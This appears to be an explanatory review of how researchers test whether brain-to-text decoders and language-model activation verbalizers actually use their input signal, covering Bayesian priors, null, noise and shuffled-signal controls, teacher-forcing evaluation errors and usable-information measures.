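# Telling genuine readout from prior-driven hallucination in activation-to-text decoders

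## How a decoder can produce correct text without reading its signal

An activation-to-text decoder is a program that takes a recording of the internal state of a brain or an artificial neural network and writes sentences from it. Neuroscientists build such decoders to work out which words a person heard or read, and AI researchers build them to describe in ordinary English what a language model represents while it processes a text. Decoders in both fields often contain their own language model to turn the recorded numbers into grammatical sentences. That language model can write plausible text without any recording, and some of that text will be correct. Even fluent, correct output therefore doesn't show that the decoder used the recording.

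### What the signal is

A decoder's signal is the recording it receives. Brain recordings commonly come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), electroencephalography (EEG) or magnetoencephalography (MEG). fMRI detects changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity after a few seconds, rather than nerve impulses themselves. In humans the response typically lasts about three seconds, according to the review *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*. A listener hears several words in that time, so the responses to them overlap. fMRI also has coarse spatial resolution. A voxel, the smallest cube of tissue the scan distinguishes, measures about a cubic millimetre and contains one to two million neurons and other cells, according to an estimate in *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance*.

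EEG measures small voltages on the scalp, and MEG measures the magnetic fields that the brain's electrical currents produce around the head. Both are fast enough to follow single words but locate activity poorly. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) used EEG and MEG recordings from 723 people who read or listened to five million words in three languages. MEG was easier to decode than EEG, and reading was easier to decode than listening.

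A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it holds a long vector of numbers called an activation. Researchers can copy these numbers exactly, whereas a scanner's measurements are noisy. In models that process text from left to right, the activation at one position depends only on the text up to that position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes this property in its attempt to reconstruct the prompt from activations. The difficulty is interpreting activations, since nobody can look at several thousand numbers and see what they represent.

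An activation verbalizer is a language model that receives the activations of another model, the target model, and describes them or answers questions about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one design. The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace the vector that would normally represent this token at the first layer with the target model's activation. The verbalizer then writes an explanation one token at a time. Each token depends on the activation, but also on the instructions in the prompt, the words already written and everything the verbalizer learned in training. Nothing in this setup ensures that the activation has much influence on the explanation.

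### Bayes' rule and the pull of the prior

Bayes' rule states how a decoder ought to combine what it receives with what it already finds likely:

p(text | signal) ∝ p(signal | text) × p(text)

The left side is the probability of a text given the recording, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The likelihood, p(signal | text), is the probability of getting this recording if that text were correct. The prior, p(text), is the probability the decoder assigns to the text before it receives any signal. If a recording is equally probable under every candidate text, the likelihood does not distinguish between them, and the left side equals the prior.

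Some brain decoders calculate the two terms separately. *Gaussian mixture models and semantic gating improve reconstructions from human brain activity* combines a model of the fMRI response to an image with a model of which images are likely. *Spatiotemporally resolved multivariate pattern analysis for M/EEG* uses the rule to turn a model that predicts EEG or MEG activity from a stimulus into one that predicts the stimulus from the activity. A verbalizer's training mixes the prior and the reading of the signal in the same weights, so a researcher cannot remove one and examine the other. The rule still describes what a good reader of the signal would do, and a small example shows how it can mislead an evaluator.

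Suppose a person in a scanner hears one of two sentences. Sentence A, "She opened the door", has a prior of 0.9, and sentence B, "She opened the drawer", has a prior of 0.1. A decoder that doesn't use the scan and always writes A will be right 90% of the time on a test set with those proportions. The same decoder will be right 50% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of A and B.

Now suppose the scan carries some evidence, and a particular recording is three times as probable if the person heard B as it is if the person heard A. The prior odds of nine to one in favour of A then fall to three to one. The decoder should give A a probability of 0.75 and still write "She opened the door". Only evidence stronger than nine to one in favour of B would change the sentence.

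Suppose every scan is one of two types. The first type appears 75% of the time when the person hears B and 25% of the time when the person hears A, and these percentages are reversed for the second type. A decoder that follows Bayes' rule perfectly will lower its probability for A to 0.75 or raise it to about 0.96, depending on the scan. A is still more likely in both cases, so the decoder writes A every time. Its output is identical to that of the decoder that ignored the scan, even though the Bayesian decoder uses all the available evidence. If the prior were even, the same Bayesian decoder would write whichever of A or B the scan favored and be right 75% of the time.

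An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without a no-signal baseline, which is the same decoder's score with the signal left out. It also needs a description of the test set, because guessing can score well when some answers are much more common than others. Errors are hard to detect from the wording, too. When the person heard "drawer", the decoder writes "door" in a sentence as confident and grammatical as its correct ones. In work on verbalizers, a fluent, specific claim that is false of the input or unsupported by the activation is called confabulation.

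Questions also shift the prior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. They point out that if they had asked a question-answering verbalizer whether the model represented the user as Russian, it could have guessed a plausible answer from the question. A no-signal baseline for such a verbalizer has to keep the question and remove only the activation.

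### Dependence, added information and truth

Saying that a decoder "reads" a brain or a model can mean at least three things: that its output depends on the signal, that the signal adds information beyond the text one already has, or that what the decoder writes is true of the system. Any of these claims can be true while another is false, and they require different experiments.

To test whether the output depends on the signal, researchers remove the signal or corrupt it. Besides the no-signal baseline, they can use a noise control, which trains or tests the decoder on random numbers, or a shuffled-signal control, which gives it a real recording from a different item. The shuffled-signal control is often more demanding because the recording generally resembles the correct one and lacks only the connection to the right answer. If the score stays the same, the decoder did not need the signal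 to achieve it.

A decoder can pass all of these and still write falsehoods. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a case from Chalnev, who trained a verbalizer together with a second model that turns its descriptions back into activations. The descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. Chalnev took this as evidence that the cycle was working, "not that the descriptions are good". This caution is justified because false descriptions can also help identify activations. A verbalizer that wrote "a text about sailing" for every recipe and "a text about cooking" for every ship's log would still help its partner model find the right activation.

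An input-only baseline tests whether the signal adds information beyond the text. The baseline is a language model that gets the text the target model processed but none of the target model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated their verbalizer on tasks such as classification, and they acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score high on all of them. They used the scores to compare verbalizers with each other, and the tasks are still suitable for that. A same-text control compares cases in which the tokens at the reading point are identical but the target model's internal state differs, so those tokens cannot explain a difference between the descriptions.

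Truth is the hardest to test, because there is often nothing to check a description against. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note that the true causes of a model's behavior are usually unknown, so they test explanations indirectly, by whether they help someone predict what the model will do after an edit to the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted false claims in their verbalizer's output, but only claims about the input text, which anyone can look up, and not claims about what the model was thinking. Counterfactual patching comes closer to testing truth. The experimenter replaces an activation with one from a case that differs in a single known respect and checks whether the description changes to match. A match supports the part of the description that concerns the altered fact but gives little evidence about the rest.

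*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how an answer can depend on the signal and be correct, yet be unsupported as a claim about the target model. The target model processes a text that mentions a person called Alice, and a researcher asks the verbalizer which country Alice comes from. The verbalizer may find the country in the activation, or it may recover only the name and supply the country from its own knowledge of Alice. In the second case, the answer still depends on the signal, since a different name would have produced a different country, and it may well be correct about Alice. But the target model may never have learned where Alice comes from, so the answer isn't evidence that it did.

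### Recovering a stimulus and recovering an input

The whole purpose of a brain decoder is to recover text. The experimenter knows which words the participant heard, but uses them only for training and scoring. In the intended use, such as communication with someone who cannot speak, there is no transcript to consult, and a decoder succeeds if it produces one from the recording alone. The main worry is that the sentences come from the prior rather than the recording.

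A verbalizer's user normally already knows the input text, because they typed the prompt or have the log of the conversation. Li and colleagues call a verbalizer that conveys only the input "of questionable utility" for interpretability, because they want to learn about the target model. Recovering the input would be a success in neuroscience, but here it is a rival explanation for a verbalizer's correct answers. In this explanation, called text inversion, the verbalizer recovers the input from the activations, then answers from that text as any language model could. Li and colleagues found that text inversion accounts for a good part of the apparent success of early verbalizers. Controls that use noise or shuffled signals cannot detect it, because an inverter depends completely on its signal.

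Activations allow a more complete recovery of the input than any brain scan does. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in standard left-to-right models, with probability one over the random starting weights, two different prompts never produce the same activation at the last token. They found no such collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. Exceptions require special circumstances, such as rounding the numbers coarsely (quantization) or deliberately giving two words the same vector. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the exact prompt from the activations at all positions of one layer. It starts at the first position, tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the recorded activation, keeps that token and moves on to the next position.

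SIPIT would be a perfect decoder by the standards of brain research, but a researcher using it to understand the target model would only get back the prompt they started with. It is useful to someone who has the activations but not the text. Nikolaou and colleagues mention an adversary who obtains activations through a leak or a shared computing service.

### What "extra information" can mean

Even a good verbalizer usually cannot provide information, in Claude Shannon's sense, that is in a model's activations but not in its input. The activations follow from the input and the weights, the fixed numbers that the model acquired in training, so anyone who has both can compute every activation. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) make this argument for BERT, an earlier language model. By the data-processing inequality, no computation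 on a sentence can increase its Shannon information about anything else, so BERT's representation of a sentence contains no more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. They concluded that probing representations for such properties may not be well grounded, and that the field needed a formal account of how easy information is to extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had offered such an account a few weeks before. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. In Shannon's sense it contains the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal them. To a reader who cannot break the cipher it is worth next to nothing, and decryption makes it useful without adding any Shannon information. They therefore define information relative to a set V of prediction methods that the reader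 is able to use. Let Hᵥ(Y) be the lowest average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer) that any method in V achieves when it predicts Y with no evidence, and let Hᵥ(Y | X) be the lowest it achieves with the evidence X. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, this equals Shannon mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information. The definition also requires that a reader can always ignore the evidence, so the result is never negative.

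In the scanner example, the uncertainty between "door" and "drawer" is about 0.47 bits before the scan. A reader who can apply Bayes' rule to the two types of scan reduces it by about 0.07 bits. This small gain shows up in the measure but not in the accuracy of the written sentences, which stays at 90%. For a reader who can only make fixed guesses, the same scan contains no usable information.

Usable information can also measure precisely what a signal adds. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply to Pimentel and colleagues that measuring Shannon information was never the goal, since a network does useful work when it makes a property easier to read off. They train one predictor on a baseline together with the representation and another on the baseline with zeros in the representation's place, then subtract the second score from the first. Scoring the representation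 and the baseline separately would instead penalize the representation for leaving out what the baseline already supplies. The choice of method can change a finding. In ELMo, an older language model, the upper of two layers scored 0.04 bits below the lower on basic parts of speech under separate scoring, but 0.02 bits below when both predictors were also given the word itself. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still uses the same conditional measure. For a verbalizer, the corresponding test compares a reader given the transcript and the description with a reader given only the transcript.

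The argument that activations contain nothing extra assumes a reader who knows the weights, and an auditor may not. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes three copies of one model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. All three received the same chat template and user message, but the verbalizer gave a different answer for each. Nobody could have told the copies apart from that text alone, so the activations supplied information about the weights, even in Shannon's sense. An auditor who has the weights is hardly better off in practice, because billions of numbers are too hard to interpret directly. Li and colleagues have this sort of reader in mind when they define privileged information as information that one can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

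Since computation can create usable information, it also matters which model did the computing. A description may help its reader because the target model had worked something out and the verbalizer reported it, or because the verbalizer recovered the topic of the text and did the reasoning itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' most serious worry about faithfulness is that the verbalizer could perform inference beyond what the activation encodes and describe structure that is not there. An input-only baseline guards against this mistake only if the baseline model is about as capable as the verbalizer. With a weaker baseline, the verbalizer's own reasoning would look like information from the target model.

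## Brain decoders with a separate prior, and the first null tests, 2008–2023

Jack Gallant's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, built several picture and film decoders with a separate prior, which researchers could examine or replace without changing the part that interpreted the scan. These decoders begin with an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a stimulus. Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011), in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, argue that deriving an optimal decoder from an encoding model is straightforward, but deriving an encoding model from a decoder is much harder. The encoding model supplies the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and researchers can fit it and check its predictions on new recordings before they choose a prior.

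### Picking the right image from a list

Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, fitted encoding models to fMRI recordings from two of the paper's authors, who each looked at 1,750 photographs. For every voxel in three early visual areas, the researchers estimated which part of the picture, which orientations, and what level of detail (coarse or fine) it responded to most strongly. The two participants then looked at 120 new photographs. A program predicted the activity each of the 120 would produce and, for each recording, chose the photograph whose prediction correlated best with the measured activity.

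Kay and colleagues call this task identification. The decoder chooses from a finite set of candidates that includes the right one, whereas in reconstruction it gets no candidates. Their program identified 110 of the 120 photographs (92%) for one participant and 86 (72%) for the other, compared with 0.8% expected by chance. These scores came from activity averaged over 13 viewings of each photograph. With single viewings, accuracy fell to 51% and 32%.

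A prior cannot raise this score by itself. Suppose a decoder ignores the scan and chooses candidate 1 with probability q₁, candidate 2 with probability q₂, and so on up to N candidates. Each candidate is the right answer equally often, so the expected accuracy is

(q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N) / N = 1/N

because the probabilities add up to 1. A decoder that always picks the most typical photograph will be right about that photograph and wrong about the other 119. The same reasoning applies to text. If a language model writes a fluent story without using the scan, and a researcher matches the story to one of N transcripts, the match will be right 1/N of the time on average. Equally frequent answers remove the advantage of the decoder that always wrote "She opened the door". A prior can still help a decoder that does use the scan, for instance by turning a few recovered words into a sentence that resembles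 the right transcript.

The score also depends on how many candidates there are. To estimate accuracy for very large sets, Kay and colleagues used the formula

accuracy = (1 − h)^(s − 1)

where s is the number of candidates and h is the fraction of all images whose predicted activity fits the recording better than the right image's does. If h is one in a thousand, the decoder will be right 89% of the time with 120 candidates but only 37% of the time with 1,000. The measured decline was much gentler. For the better participant, accuracy fell from 92% with 100 candidates to 82% with 1,000, and the researchers estimated that it would stay above 10% for sets of up to about 200 billion images.

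A decoder can score high on identification while recovering little of the picture. Choosing one of 120 equally likely photographs takes 6.9 bits, a tiny part of the information in a photograph. Kay and colleagues also tested a simpler encoding model that kept the location and size of the region each voxel responded to but discarded the voxel's preferences for orientation and detail. It still identified 55% of the 120 photographs, averaged over the two participants, compared with 82% for the full model. The difference between the models was much clearer with larger sets. The researchers estimated that accuracy would fall to 10% at about 126,000 candidates for the simpler model and about three billion for the full model.

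The program tended to confuse photographs that looked alike, as we would expect if noise in the recording caused the mistakes. A decoder that relied on its prior would instead make the same few choices whatever the person saw.

### Priors made of photographs and film clips

Reconstruction has no list of candidates, so the decoder needs some other source of possible images. Naselaris and colleagues took this step with the data from Kay's experiment in *Bayesian Reconstruction of Natural Images from Human Brain Activity* (2009). They combined three components:

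p(image | scan) ∝ p(early areas | image) × p(anterior areas | image) × p(image)

The first term on the right is a structural encoding model, which uses the edges and textures of an image to predict activity in early visual areas. The next is a semantic model, which uses the kind of scene to predict activity in visual areas further forward. Naselaris and colleagues later reported that the two models predicted voxel activity equally well, but in different groups of voxels. The last term is the prior, which contains information about the structure and content of natural images.

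Because the prior was a separate term, the researchers could change it while keeping the brain models fixed, and they found that it substantially affected the quality of the reconstructions. A decoder that selects its answers from a collection of real photographs always produces a realistic image, even when the image is wrong.

Nishimoto, Vu and colleagues extended the method to film in *Reconstructing visual experiences from brain activity evoked by natural movies* (2011). Their encoding model predicted each voxel's response from "motion energy", a measure of how patterns move at each place on the screen. For the prior, they collected about 18 million seconds (5,000 hours) of YouTube video, according to Gallant's description of the project for Labocine (2011). None of it overlapped with the films the participants watched. The program predicted the brain activity for every clip, selected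 the 100 clips whose predictions were closest to the recorded activity, and averaged them into one blurry film.

The xcorr blog post *Decoding fMRI activity evoked by natural movies* (2011) explains why the team averaged 100 clips. Even 5,000 hours is a sparse sample of all possible films, so the most probable clip was a poor estimate. Weighting all the clips by their probability did not work well either, because two or three clips typically received nearly all the weight. Averaging the top 100 gave a more stable result.

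This prior's contribution is easy to inspect. Each clip counts once, so the ranking depends only on how well the clips fit the scan, and the prior affects the result only through the choice of videos in the library. A no-signal baseline would be the average of 100 randomly chosen clips, which anyone could compute and compare with a reconstruction. Averaging also makes some of the uncertainty visible, in a way that a language model's sentences don't. A face is clear in the average if it is in the same position across the selected clips, and blurred if its position varies.

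### A decoder for continuous language

A library of recorded examples would not work for stories. Even if only 1,000 words were plausible at each position, there would be 10³⁰ possible ten-word passages. *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Jerry Tang, Amanda LeBel, Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth, 2023) therefore used a language model to propose candidates during decoding.

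They first built an encoding model for each participant from about 16 hours of fMRI recordings of that person listening to spoken stories. GPT, an early OpenAI language model, converted the stories' words into vectors that represented their meaning in context. A linear regression then estimated how each voxel's activity over the following seconds depended on these vectors. With the encoding model, the researchers could predict the brain activity that any sequence of words should produce.

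fMRI is too slow to show individual words, so the decoder also needed to know how many words to write. A separate word-rate model estimated from activity in auditory and speech areas when the person had heard words. At each estimated word time, the decoder did the following:

1. It took the list of word sequences it currently considered best, called the beam.
2. A version of GPT proposed likely next words for each sequence.
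3. The encoding model predicted the brain activity for each extended sequence and calculated how probable the actual recording would be under that prediction.
4. The decoder kept the sequences with the highest likelihoods as the new beam and discarded the rest.

This procedure, a beam search, keeps several versions of a sentence until later brain activity favors one of them. It also applies the prior and the likelihood in separate steps. The language model generates candidate words, and the encoding model then selects among them. The right word therefore cannot appear in the sentence if the language model never generates it, regardless of the scan data.

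### Null sequences from the language model alone

The separation made a direct null test possible. Tang and colleagues ran the same search with the same language model, but replaced the likelihoods in step 3 with random numbers. The resulting stories were fluent and had words at the times the word-rate model had estimated, but brain activity did not influence which words they contained. The researchers generated 200 of these null sequences and scored each against the words the participant had heard.

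The p-value was the fraction of null sequences that scored at least as well as the real decoder. If four of the 200 had done so, p would be 0.02. The team corrected for the number of tests by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results they called significant.

This null is more demanding than a comparison with random words, which any grammatical story would probably beat. The null sequences have the language model's fluency and its bias toward typical story events. They also share the estimated word times, so the decoder gets no credit for producing the right number of words, and the null serves as a no-signal baseline for word choice. Later researchers instead used noise controls, which also work when the prior and the brain model can't be separated.

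The decoder outperformed the null for all three participants on stories not used in training. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of two texts, between 72% and 82% of the time points in the test story scored significantly above chance. The exact wording was mostly wrong. Word error rate is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to obtain the correct text, divided by the length of that text. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 for the decoder and averaged about 0.96 for the null sequences. In notes on the preprint, Andy Matuschak calls word error rate misleading here because the decoder is meant to recover the gist of what a person heard.

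In one passage, the narrator recalled not knowing whether to scream, cry or run away, and then saying "leave me alone". The decoder's output described someone starting to scream and cry, after which "she" said "I told you to leave me alone". The output kept the gist, including the distress and the request, but lost the indecision and changed who was speaking.

Generic fluency is a poor explanation for a match like this, since the null sequences were just as fluent and scored worse. But the test doesn't show how many of the correct details came from the brain, because even a small p-value measures only how rarely the null does as well, not how much information the decoder extracted. Suppose the scan had revealed only that someone was upset and wanted another person to go away. The encoding model would have favored sentences about quarrels, and the language model could have supplied "cry" after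 "scream" because the two words often appear together. The result would beat 200 stories on unrelated subjects, even though some of its accurate details were guesses. Measuring the scan's contribution to those details would require a null matched on topic, such as stories about quarrels that the same model wrote without the scan.

### Imagined speech, silent films and other people's brains

Tang and colleagues then tried the same decoders on tasks without any spoken words. Participants imagined telling five one-minute stories in the scanner and told them aloud outside it to provide transcripts. For each scan, the researchers picked the transcript most similar to the decoder's text. This identified the right story every time, compared with 20% by guessing. Because this is an identification test, fluency alone cannot explain the result. But with only five candidates, the subject of the story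 might be enough to tell them apart. Chalnev's test of verbalizer descriptions uses the same principle with 1,000 candidates.

The participants also watched four short films without sound. The decoded text was significantly closer than the null sequences to the descriptions that narrators provide for visually impaired viewers. The decoder had learned only from people listening to stories, so this result suggests that it used activity related to meaning and not just to the sound of speech. The comparison has the same limit as before, because a decoder can beat the null by recovering the general course of events in a film while the language model fills in the rest.

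Another experiment tested whether a decoder would work on someone whose data had not been used to train it. The researchers anatomically aligned several participants' brains and trained decoders for each person on data from the others. These decoders performed barely above chance and significantly worse than decoders trained on the person's own data. The researchers were mainly concerned with mental privacy, but the experiment is also a useful control. A decoder trained on other people has the same language model and receives a real recording of the right story, so its weak results show that a fluent prior and a real recording aren't enough without an encoding model that fits the person.

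Finally, participants tried to resist decoding while a story played by counting by sevens, naming and imagining animals, or silently telling themselves a different story. Naming animals and telling another story both lowered decoding performance significantly compared with ordinary listening. The soundtrack and the language model were the same in every condition, so the drop must have come from changes in brain activity caused by these mental tasks.

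## Noise and permuted brain signals as tests of brain-to-text models, 2022–2026

Tang and colleagues could generate null sequences because their language model and encoding model were separate. Around the same time, other researchers fed brain recordings directly into a pretrained language model and trained the combination to write the text. Such a decoder has no separate likelihood to replace with random numbers, so researchers have to change the recording itself to test whether the decoder uses it.

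### EEG as input to a pretrained language model

Wang and Ji (2021), in *Open Vocabulary Electroencephalography-To-Text Decoding and Zero-shot Sentiment Classification*, combined EEG with BART, a language model pretrained to repair damaged text. They used ZuCo, a public collection of EEG and eye-tracking recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. The eye tracker showed which word a person was looking at, so they could cut the EEG into word-by-word segments. They described each segment with 840 numbers for signal strength in eight frequency bands across the electrodes. They added a network that turned these numbers into vectors BART could take in place of word vectors, and trained the network and BART together to produce the sentence.

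Earlier systems of this kind had vocabularies of about 250 words. Wang and Ji's decoder could output any of BART's 50,265 tokens, and none of the test sentences appeared in the training data. It scored 40.1% on BLEU-1, which is roughly the share of words in the output that also occur in the correct text, with a penalty for output that is too short. The same network trained without BART's pretrained weights scored 24.7%.

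In *DeWave*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) added a step between the EEG and BART that replaces each EEG vector with the nearest of 2,048 learned vectors, which they call a codex. They hoped this would smooth out differences between people's brain waves. DeWave scored 41.35% on EEG divided word by word, and about 21% on raw EEG, without an eye tracker to mark the words.

### Teacher forcing

These decoders write one token at a time. The probability they assign to a whole sentence is a product:

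p(s₁ … s_T | E) = p(s₁ | E) × p(s₂ | E, s₁) × … × p(s_T | E, s₁ … s_T₋₁)

Here E is the EEG recording and s₁ to s_T are the tokens of the sentence. During training, the earlier tokens in each term come from the correct sentence rather than the decoder's output. This practice, called teacher forcing, is a standard way to train language models because an early mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the example. In actual use, the correct sentence isn't available, so the decoder has to continue from its own words.

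Suppose the correct sentence is "He was born in New York", and a decoder that makes no use of the EEG takes a test with teacher forcing:

| Correct words supplied | Decoder's next word | Correct next word |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | The | He |
| He | was | was |
| He was | a | born |
| He was born | in | in |
| He was born in | London | New |
| He was born in New | York | York |

The output is "The was a in London York". Three of its six words occur in the correct sentence, so BLEU-1 is 50%. Without teacher forcing, the same decoder would continue from its own first word, "The", and might produce "The film is a great success", which scores zero.

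The published examples from both systems contain this kind of broken text. Wang and Ji's decoder wrote "New Francisco" where the text had "San Juan", and "Hitler" in a sentence about the chemist Adolf Windaus. Wang and Ji took these errors as a sign that the decoder had recognized whether each name was a place or a person. But "Francisco" often follows "San", and "Hitler" often follows "Adolf", so a language model given the correct first word of each name could make both errors without any EEG.

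Wang and Ji tested their decoder this way by mistake. A blog post, *Correction on (AAAI 2022) Open Vocabulary EEG-To-Text Decoding*, traces the error to a line of their evaluation code that passed the correct sentence to the model together with the EEG. In their code repository, *EEG To Text*, Wang and Ji now acknowledge that the bug, which other researchers found, made their assessment of the model inaccurate. They link to corrected code and have archived their own version. Duan and colleagues, by contrast, disclosed that they used teacher forcing. They kept it so that their scores would be comparable with Wang and Ji's, and acknowledged that it reduces the task to classifying one word at a time.

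### Four combinations of EEG and noise

Teacher forcing inflates scores, but that doesn't show whether the decoder uses the EEG. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Jo, Yang and colleagues, including Duan, tested this separately. They trained Wang and Ji's decoder on either EEG or random numbers of the same length, then tested each version on both. They repeated the experiment with two other pretrained language models, Pegasus and T5, in place of BART, and scored every version with and without teacher forcing.

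The table shows their BLEU-1 scores (%) for the mix of reading tasks on which Wang and Ji had reported 40.1%. Each column heading lists the training input first and the test input second.

| Language model | Teacher forcing in the test | EEG, EEG | EEG, noise | Noise, EEG | Noise, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Yes | 41.22 | 41.22 | 41.63 | 41.61 |
| BART | No | 11.58 | 11.26 | 11.84 | 11.78 |
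| Pegasus | Yes | 41.18 | 41.06 | 41.89 | 41.73 |
| Pegasus | No | 10.57 | 11.14 | 9.06 | 9.08 |
| T5 | Yes | 46.03 | 45.55 | 45.62 | 45.75 |
| T5 | No | 16.76 | 15.70 | 15.86 | 16.26 |

Training and testing a decoder on noise is the most informative control. Such a decoder can learn the dataset's style and common phrases but nothing about anyone's brain. With BART, it scored slightly higher than the decoder trained and tested on EEG, with or without teacher forcing. Testing an EEG-trained decoder on noise shows whether that particular decoder relies on the EEG signal. With teacher forcing, the EEG-trained BART decoder scored the same on noise as on EEG, to two decimal places.

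T5 may be an exception. Without teacher forcing, its score fell by about one point when the researchers replaced the EEG with noise at test time, and by a similar amount on another mix of tasks. But a T5 trained and tested on noise scored within half a point of one trained and tested on EEG. Jo and colleagues report single scores without error bars, so readers cannot tell whether T5 picked up any of the EEG signal.

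One of the film reviews in the test set describes a crime drama that is everything its title "implies" and comes from the "Tinseltown" assembly line. Duan and colleagues had highlighted "implies" as a word that DeWave got right. With teacher forcing, Jo and colleagues' noise-only decoder also produced "implies", as well as the fragment "seltown", which is easy to predict after "Tin". Without teacher forcing, the decoders produced fluent sentences unrelated to the review, about a member of the Democratic National Committee in the EEG version and someone educated at Trinity College, Cambridge, in the noise version. Most outputs started with "He was", a typical opening for the Wikipedia biographies in ZuCo.

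The noise scores also cast doubt on one of Wang and Ji's explanations. Their decoder scored 37.4% when the data included a task in which people read sentences to answer a question, and 40.1% when ordinary reading replaced that task. They suggested that looking for an answer changes the EEG. But Jo and colleagues' noise-only BART showed a similar gap between the same two mixes, 39.7% against 41.6%, so differences between the texts could account for most of the gap in Wang and Ji's scores.

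In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) compared eight models on ZuCo, including DeWave, which Jo and colleagues had not rerun. As a control, they trained and tested the models on noise. Without teacher forcing, DeWave scored 14.36% with EEG and 14.42% with noise, and none of the eight models did significantly better with EEG than with noise. These results show that the models did not learn to use the EEG in ZuCo, but a better model or better data might still reveal information about language in EEG.

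### Shuffled scans

When a decoder scores lower on noise than on brain recordings, the drop is hard to interpret. Random numbers lack properties that all real recordings share, such as smooth changes over time and correlations between neighboring sensors. A decoder trained on real recordings may score lower on such unfamiliar input even if it never learned to connect a recording with a particular sentence.

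A shuffled-signal control avoids this problem because it uses real recordings. Ye, Ai and colleagues used it as their main control in *BrainLLM* (2023), which appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Generative language reconstruction from brain recordings*.

BrainLLM converts fMRI recordings into vectors and places them in the prompt of Llama-2, a language model with seven billion parameters, much as a verbalizer receives an activation. The researchers kept Llama-2's weights fixed and trained only the small conversion network and two marker vectors around its output. In the main task, the prompt also contained the words the participant had just read or heard, and the model had to write the next three to ten words. The preceding text raises the score, but the shuffled control received the same text, so the difference between the model's score and the control's still measures the effect of having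 the right scan.

Ye and colleagues also ran Llama-2 with no brain input at all, and the shuffled control did significantly better than this no-signal baseline. The wrong scan had no information about the next words, but the trained vectors had picked up the general style of the dataset, such as the Wikipedia-like wording of one collection. The advantage of BrainLLM over plain Llama-2 therefore has two parts:

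score(right scan) − score(no scan) = [score(right scan) − score(wrong scan)] + [score(wrong scan) − score(no scan)]

Only the first bracket depends on which scan the decoder received. Researchers who compare their decoder with an ordinary language model would attribute both brackets to the brain. Ye and colleagues found the same effect when they reimplemented Tang and colleagues' method.

One of several measures of the first bracket is the win rate, the share of test items for which the correct continuation was more probable with the right scan than with the wrong one. If the scan made no difference, the win rate would be about 50%.

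| Dataset | Participants | Win rate | BLEU-1, right scan | BLEU-1, wrong scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira (reading sentences) | 5 | 64.9% | 34.32% | 32.69% |
| Huth (listening to stories) | 8 | 78.9% | 18.99% | 16.68% |
| Narratives (listening to stories) | 28 | 66.5% | 13.75% | 12.69% |

All of these differences were statistically significant, so BrainLLM passed a control that the ZuCo decoders had not faced and would presumably have failed. But the effect on the text was small. The right scan added 1 to 2.5 points of BLEU-1, and the decoder kept at least 88% of its score with the wrong scan. In a separate test, 202 people compared 3,000 pairs of outputs from the Huth data. They judged the text from the right scan closer to the original 48.4% of the time and the text from the wrong scan closer 39.2% of the time, and could not choose the rest of the time.

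The win rate can be high even when the text barely changes. It depends on probabilities, which a scan can shift without changing the sentence, as in the "door" and "drawer" example. It also counts even a tiny increase in probability as a win, so it doesn't measure how much information the decoder got from the scan.

The scans helped most where the language model's own predictions were poor. The win rate was somewhat higher for continuations to which the language model assigned low probability, though the correlations were weak (0.08 to 0.15). Removing the preceding text raised the win rate to 89% on the Pereira data and 88% on the Huth data, but reduced the overlap with the correct words. The prior is weaker with less context, so the scan has more influence on the output.

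The researchers here randomly assigned short stretches of text to training and testing, so both sets could include parts of the same story, and a decoder might do well by recognizing the story. Ye and colleagues checked this on the Huth data by holding out whole stories, and report results in line with the main ones. The wrong scan used as a control will still usually come from a passage on another subject, so this control, like Tang and colleagues' null sequences, is not matched on topic.

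Shuffling can also exaggerate how much the signal adds, because a wrong recording can mislead a decoder that uses its input. Suppose "door" and "drawer" are equally likely, and the decoder gives a probability of 0.75 to whichever sentence the scan favors. Its average surprise at the correct sentence is 0.81 bits with the right scan, 1 bit with no scan and 1.21 bits with a scan from a random other trial. The scan adds 0.19 bits, but comparing it with shuffled scans gives 0.40. A decoder trained on noise from the start, like the one Jo and colleagues used, avoids this exaggeration because it has learned not to rely on its input.

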